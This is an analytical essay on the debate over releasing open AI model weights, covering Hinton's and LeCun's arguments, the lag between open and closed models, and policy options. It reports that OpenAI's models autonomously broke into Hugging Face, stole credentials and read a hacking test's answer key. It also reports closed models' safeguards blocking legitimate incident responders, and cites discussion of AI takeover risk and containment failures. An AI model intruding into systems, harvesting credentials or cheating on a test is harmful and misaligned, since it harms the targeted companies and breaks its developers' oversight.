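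Most countries can't afford to train a leading model alone, so LeCun is promoting a joint one called Project Tapestry. Each partner would train on its own books, recordings and other material, using its own computers if it has them. The partners would keep this data to themselves and exchange only the numbers the model had learned from it, as often as possible, so that a shared model would gradually learn from all their data. Anyone could then adapt the result to a particular population with the same cheap fine-tuning that worries Hinton.

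Hinton doesn't seem to have answered this argument. His best answer would be that cultural diversity doesn't require releasing dangerous abilities. An assistant that speaks Kazakh and knows Kazakh history doesn't need to be good at breaking into computer networks, and Hinton has objected only to the release of large models. A country could also adapt a closed model through its developer's service, though it would then depend on a foreign company's permission.

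LeCun would probably say that a deliberately limited model would not be enough, since he told the UN that people "will just use the best system that's around". If the best open model is clearly worse than ChatGPT, Kazakhs will use ChatGPT. This makes the conflict with Hinton hard to avoid, because people want an assistant that can write good software, and that ability is also much of what makes a model useful for hacking. Diversity is probably LeCun's strongest argument, but it supports releasing moderately capable models much more clearly than releasing the most capable ones.

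LeCun also compares restrictions on AI with attempts to restrict the printing press and calls them "medieval obscurantism". The comparison works for a model that answers questions, but less well for AI agents, because they can carry out a task while a book can only describe one.

### Inspection and defence

In October 2023 LeCun signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, whose signatories held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The idea comes from open-source software such as Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. A programmer who finds a security flaw in the Linux code can point to the faulty lines and propose a correction, other people can check it, and everyone who runs Linux can install the new version.

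Almost every step is harder with a neural network. No single line among a trillion weights makes the model willing to write malware, so nobody can find the fault by reading through them. Researchers can test how the model behaves and, if they have the weights, study its internals, but they still understand it only partly. Correcting a fault usually means more training, which can have side effects.

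Open-source software and open-weight models differ most in what happens after a flaw is fixed. People who run Linux want the new version because the old one puts them at risk. A criminal who has downloaded a model that is good at hacking has no reason to replace it with a safer one, because the danger is to other people and the old copy will keep working.

Inspection still has some value. Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and much of what the public knows about how easily safeguards can be removed comes from such tests. The results can warn people about a model and help its developer make the next one safer. Other kinds of research need more than the weights, and Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) argues for truly open-source models instead. LeCun's claim that openness increases safety, and that this is "as true for AI as it is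 for operating systems", is therefore too strong, but researchers learn things from open weights that they couldn't learn from a closed service.

The industry's fullest statement of the case for inspection is Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which 25 companies and organisations signed at first. The signers wrote it while the US government was considering restrictions on open models. They concede much of Hinton's point by accepting that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think closed models also carry risks, because they can be stolen or misused and can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice. The signers also argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

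They had a recent example of the need for defence. Earlier that month, an autonomous AI system, which turned out to be OpenAI's own models, broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands, collected passwords and other credentials, and reached the company's production database, where they read the answer key to a hacking test. They did in hours what would have taken a skilled human weeks. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but the company had found no tampering with public models.

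When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with the closed models Claude Opus and Fable, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company as saying that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also meant it didn't have to send stolen credentials or other sensitive data to another company.

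This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need an open model, and that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every attack, since the attacking models belonged to a closed developer. It is weaker evidence for a general policy of release. A closed developer could approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, which would solve most of the problem except for privacy. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it refuses so little, which makes it just as useful to an intruder. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, which gave it a strong reason to publicise the story but doesn't make the story less true.

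### Commercial interests, and a view from someone who fears takeover

Many of the letter's signers stand to gain from open models. In his essay, Lambert explains that Nvidia prefers a market with many smaller customers, because a few dominant AI companies could design their own chips and cut into its profits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, and Lambert expects much of the company's funding for open models to end now that Huang has resigned. Chip makers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, also participate in LeCun's Tapestry project.

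The developers of closed models have the opposite interest. LeCun accuses Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to such charges in July by saying that the company had never sought to ban open-weight models. He does want to keep the most powerful chips out of China and to punish foreign developers who use the outputs of Western models for large-scale training.

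The companies don't divide as neatly as these accusations imply. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the first signers. By 2 August the list had grown to 235 companies, including OpenAI (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Google, but not Anthropic. So two companies that earn most of their AI revenue from closed models have publicly opposed restrictions on open ones, which Ng's theory wouldn't predict, although signing is easy and looks good. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

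Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the danger of AI takeover as seriously as Hinton does, and he accepts that releasing capable enough models could kill many people, mainly through biological attacks. But he has argued that release might still be worth it for a time, because it shows the public what AI can do and lets researchers outside the big companies study how to keep AI under control. If that research prevents a takeover, it could save far more people than the attacks would kill.

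This reasoning is uncomfortable and depends on guesses about both numbers, but it shows that someone can accept nearly everything Hinton says about bad actors and still favour some releases. The argument gets weaker as models improve. Researchers can learn a lot from a model that is too weak to take over anything, but if a company releases one that is strong enough to do so, nobody will be able to recall it.

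## Whether withholding weights works when other developers release theirs

By January 2025 Hinton was saying it was too late to keep large models' weights from bad actors, because Meta had released its own and other companies had followed. He is right about the models already released. *Beyond the Binary* says open-weight models have "no undo button", and a licence is a poor substitute for being able to recall them. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military projects anyway.

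Withholding weights could still work for models that nobody has released yet. A copy of Llama 2 doesn't get much more capable, apart from what people add through fine-tuning and better software, so developers could still keep the next, more dangerous model private. But all of them would have to do it, because one release supplies everyone. The least cautious developer therefore decides for the rest, a problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten developers can build a certain model and each is 90% likely to keep the weights private. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 20 developers, it is about 12%.

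### How long one developer can delay access

A developer that withholds its weights can delay wide access to its model's abilities even if no other developer does the same. If the company with the world's most capable model keeps the weights private, everyone else has to wait for another developer to release an open model that has caught up. The delay is roughly the lag between the best closed model and the best open one.

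*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag by counting the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

Other measures give longer delays. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compares this gap to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the lag in October was six to seven months for hacking, the ability most relevant to the criminals Hinton warns about. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and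 eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the figure from private tests is probably closer to the truth and 93 days is probably too short.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) offers a way to convert open models' lag in months into a difference in ability, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If progress speeds up, the same lag becomes a bigger difference in ability.

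Only the leading developer can cause the full delay by withholding its weights. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro private, people would have used the next-best open model, which may have been only weeks behind. Even if every Chinese developer had held back, the public would have had Amazon's Ergo and been 177 days behind the frontier instead of 93. The 84-day difference assumes that no other country had a better open model and that Amazon learned nothing from the Chinese ones.

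However, the calculation leaves out one benefit of keeping weights private, which is that it probably slows the leader's rivals a little. If the leader published its weights, rivals could study them and build on them, and so reach the next level sooner. Without the weights, they can still train on a closed model's answers.

### What defenders can do with a few months

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to exploit them becomes widespread. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, as did many banks and security companies, so developers who disagree about open weights agree on this much.

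Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the value of this window. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. With a lag of six to seven months, an open model of similar ability would probably appear in October or November. Software makers with access to Mythos or its findings therefore had about half a year to make repairs. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, those software makers would have had no head start.

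Security fixes help only once they reach people's computers, and a fix can reveal the flaw it corrects. Firefox's developers put fixes into the browser's public code before they ship the update to users, so an attacker can read a fix and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A delay helps a company that updates its computers within days much more than a hospital that takes a year to replace an old system.

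A four-month head start helps even less in biology. Covid vaccines took almost a year to arrive, even with huge funding, so nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. Governments could use the four months for simpler measures, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders, but only if they had already begun work on them.

But the delay recurs with every new model. If the leading developers keep withholding their weights, defenders with access to closed models will always have better tools than attackers who rely on open ones. This benefit isn't trivial, though it is more modest than keeping dangerous models out of criminals' hands permanently, which is what Hinton's comparison with fissile material suggests.

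### Who supplies open weights

When Hinton began to object to releasing weights, Meta was the obvious target. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, and Zuckerberg published an essay that called open source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The company has since shifted effort toward closed models.

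Safety may not have been Meta's main reason. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed people that spring, and it had published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A company that has fallen behind and is spending heavily to catch up has a commercial reason to stop releasing its weights. Zuckerberg was still arguing for wide distribution in July 2026, so he hasn't adopted Hinton's view.

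Meta's retreat might have mattered a great deal in 2023, but by 2025 other companies were ready to take its place. On 20 January 2025, within days of Hinton's "too late" remark, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model comparable to one that OpenAI kept closed. Less than two weeks later, when asked about releasing weights, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). He added that some colleagues disagreed and that the matter wasn't the highest priority. OpenAI nevertheless released the weights of gpt-oss that August. Competition from DeepSeek was probably part of the reason, which suggests that one company's release puts pressure on others to follow.

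Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the frontier than earlier open models, but people disagree about how close. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced Anthropic's enormous revenue. Mozilla reports that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. Closed models still held the top four places.

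The three-point gap and the half-year lag in hacking are hard to reconcile, possibly because different tests measure different things and go out of date. Cloutier and colleagues warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark is tied to a particular period. Once the best open and closed models both get nearly everything right on an old test, they will look equally good even if one is much better at harder work. The hacking results matter more to Hinton's argument than the general index does, and they suggest that K3 didn't close the gap that defenders care about.

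Another reason not to ban open models is that a ban would now disrupt many ordinary businesses, whereas in 2023 it would mostly have affected researchers and hobbyists. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March.

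### What governments and Anthropic want

The US government has, in effect, considered Hinton's proposal. In July 2024, five months after he urged regulators to stop the release of big models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting the models that existed then, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to release open models.

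In July 2026 officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open models, which prompted the industry's open letter in favour of open weights. By September, in Mozilla's words, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". A ban would have stopped law-abiding American companies from using Chinese models, including the one Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems, while a ransomware gang abroad would have kept downloading them. The ban could have reduced American dependence on China, but that has little to do with Hinton's worry.

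To address that worry, China would have to stop its own developers from releasing weights, and there is little sign that it wants to. Researchers told CBS News that China's embrace of open models is helping it catch up with the United States (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* describes them as focused mainly on matters like content control and intellectual property.

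Anthropic is the large developer whose position looks closest to Hinton's, and *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) singled it out as the big name missing from the industry letter. But Amodei denies seeking a ban. He supports limits on chips for China and on training with Western models' outputs, which would leave Moonshot free to publish whatever it builds but slow its work on the next model. If the limits worked, they would lengthen the lag between closed and open models, and so make Anthropic's own restraint more effective. They would also protect its business, since customers have less reason to pay for a closed model when an open one is only three months behind.

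### Alternatives to a ban

Most people who worry about open weights now propose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One approach is to set a threshold that allows the release of small models but not the most dangerous ones. The European Union's AI Act has a rough version of this. It exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A regulator can easily apply such a number, and it would define which models count as "big", which Hinton leaves open. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed number will gradually let more dangerous models through.

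*Beyond the Binary* recommends basing the limits on risk, with more openness for models that their developers can show are safe. This is better in principle, but it needs reliable tests and someone to enforce the results. When the report came out in July 2025, one company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release.

Staged release is meant to let a developer learn about a model before releasing its weights, which can't be undone. Thinking Machines Lab suggests starting with monitored access through a service, then perhaps letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and giving verified defenders early access. The developer widens access only when the evidence supports it. For its own model Inkling, the company ran internal tests, had four outside organisations look for problems, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous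 someone could make it. It released the weights after concluding that doing so was unlikely to add much to the risk from existing open models.

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards. It published a small version in February and larger ones over the following months while watching for misuse. In August two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the largest version, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November. The stages had given people some time to prepare, but after August OpenAI no longer controlled when the public got the model. Likewise, if a rival today will release an equivalent model in three or four months, a developer gains little from a staged release that lasts longer than that.

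Removing dangerous knowledge before release depends less on timing, because if the filtering works, the developer can publish a useful model straight away. But Thinking Machines Lab calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution", and it is least promising for hacking. It also doesn't help if a rival releases an unfiltered model, since criminals will download that one instead. However, developers give up much less by filtering than by keeping weights secret. A company like Moonshot could leave virology out of its training data and still give away an excellent coding model, so an international agreement on filtering seems more achievable than one against releasing weights.

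### What Hinton now recommends

Hinton's recent proposals cover safety testing and containment for both closed and open models. According to 虎嗅网, he heard at a closed-door briefing for US senators the idea that AI models could be approved like drugs, and he thinks governments may have only a year or two to set up such a system.

Proof of safety would be a demanding standard for open weights. The regulator would have to assess the version criminals can make by removing the model's refusals, because that version will exist soon after release. It could reasonably approve a model as a closed service and forbid the same company to publish the weights. Hinton's proposal could therefore work as a ban on releasing only the most dangerous models, which fits his original complaint well. The comparison with drugs is weaker for foreign developers. Customs officers can seize unapproved pills, but an American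 regulator can't do much about a file on a server in another country.

The scientists' letter of 13 October raises a similar problem. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the signatories, from 34 countries, wanted advanced models that can carry out cyberattacks to start out isolated from outside networks and under independent oversight. They also wanted the record of containment failures to become public eventually, and argued that companies' voluntary promises weren't enough. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) summarised the main demand as cutting such models off from the internet "by default".

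Neither the Reuters report nor Constantin's account of the letter mentions weights. The letter was mainly a response to closed developers' failures to contain their own models during testing. But developers couldn't meet its central demand if they released the weights of a model it covers, because anyone who downloaded them could connect the model to the internet in minutes. Depending on how much hacking ability a model must have to be covered, the demand might also apply to GLM-5.3, which is already public. LeCun didn't sign the letter. According to Reuters, he thought the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures and not evidence of an existential threat.

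Hinton has also become more sympathetic to slowing AI down. In February 2024 he told his Toronto audience, "I don't think we can solve it by slowing down" (reported by Balakrishnan and McIntyre). In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly, and Hinton told Australian radio that the warning was sensible. Hinton also thought it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

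His November interview with Channel 4 News suggests the same, though less clearly than the article about it implies. Kennedy, the reporter, places him in the "slow it down, fast" camp, but the phrase is Kennedy's. Hinton asked whether one should join a relatively careful company like Anthropic in the hope that it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". He wasn't convinced that the risk of China getting there first justified carrying on. In October, however, he had said that AI won't stop and that its benefits are too great to give up. He seems to have moved from rejecting a slowdown to thinking that one would be wise, without saying that he now expects one.

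If he does favour a slowdown, the question of open weights becomes more pressing. Amodei's plan, as Wood describes it, begins by placing outside evaluators within Anthropic. Leading companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit how fast capabilities advance, and coordination with authoritarian governments would come last. If the closed developers slowed down before Moonshot and DeepSeek did, the open models would catch up. On Raschka's figures, a complete halt of 93 days would erase the lead, provided the Chinese companies kept up their pace without new Western models to learn from. Defenders would then have no head start, at least until the closed developers moved ahead again.
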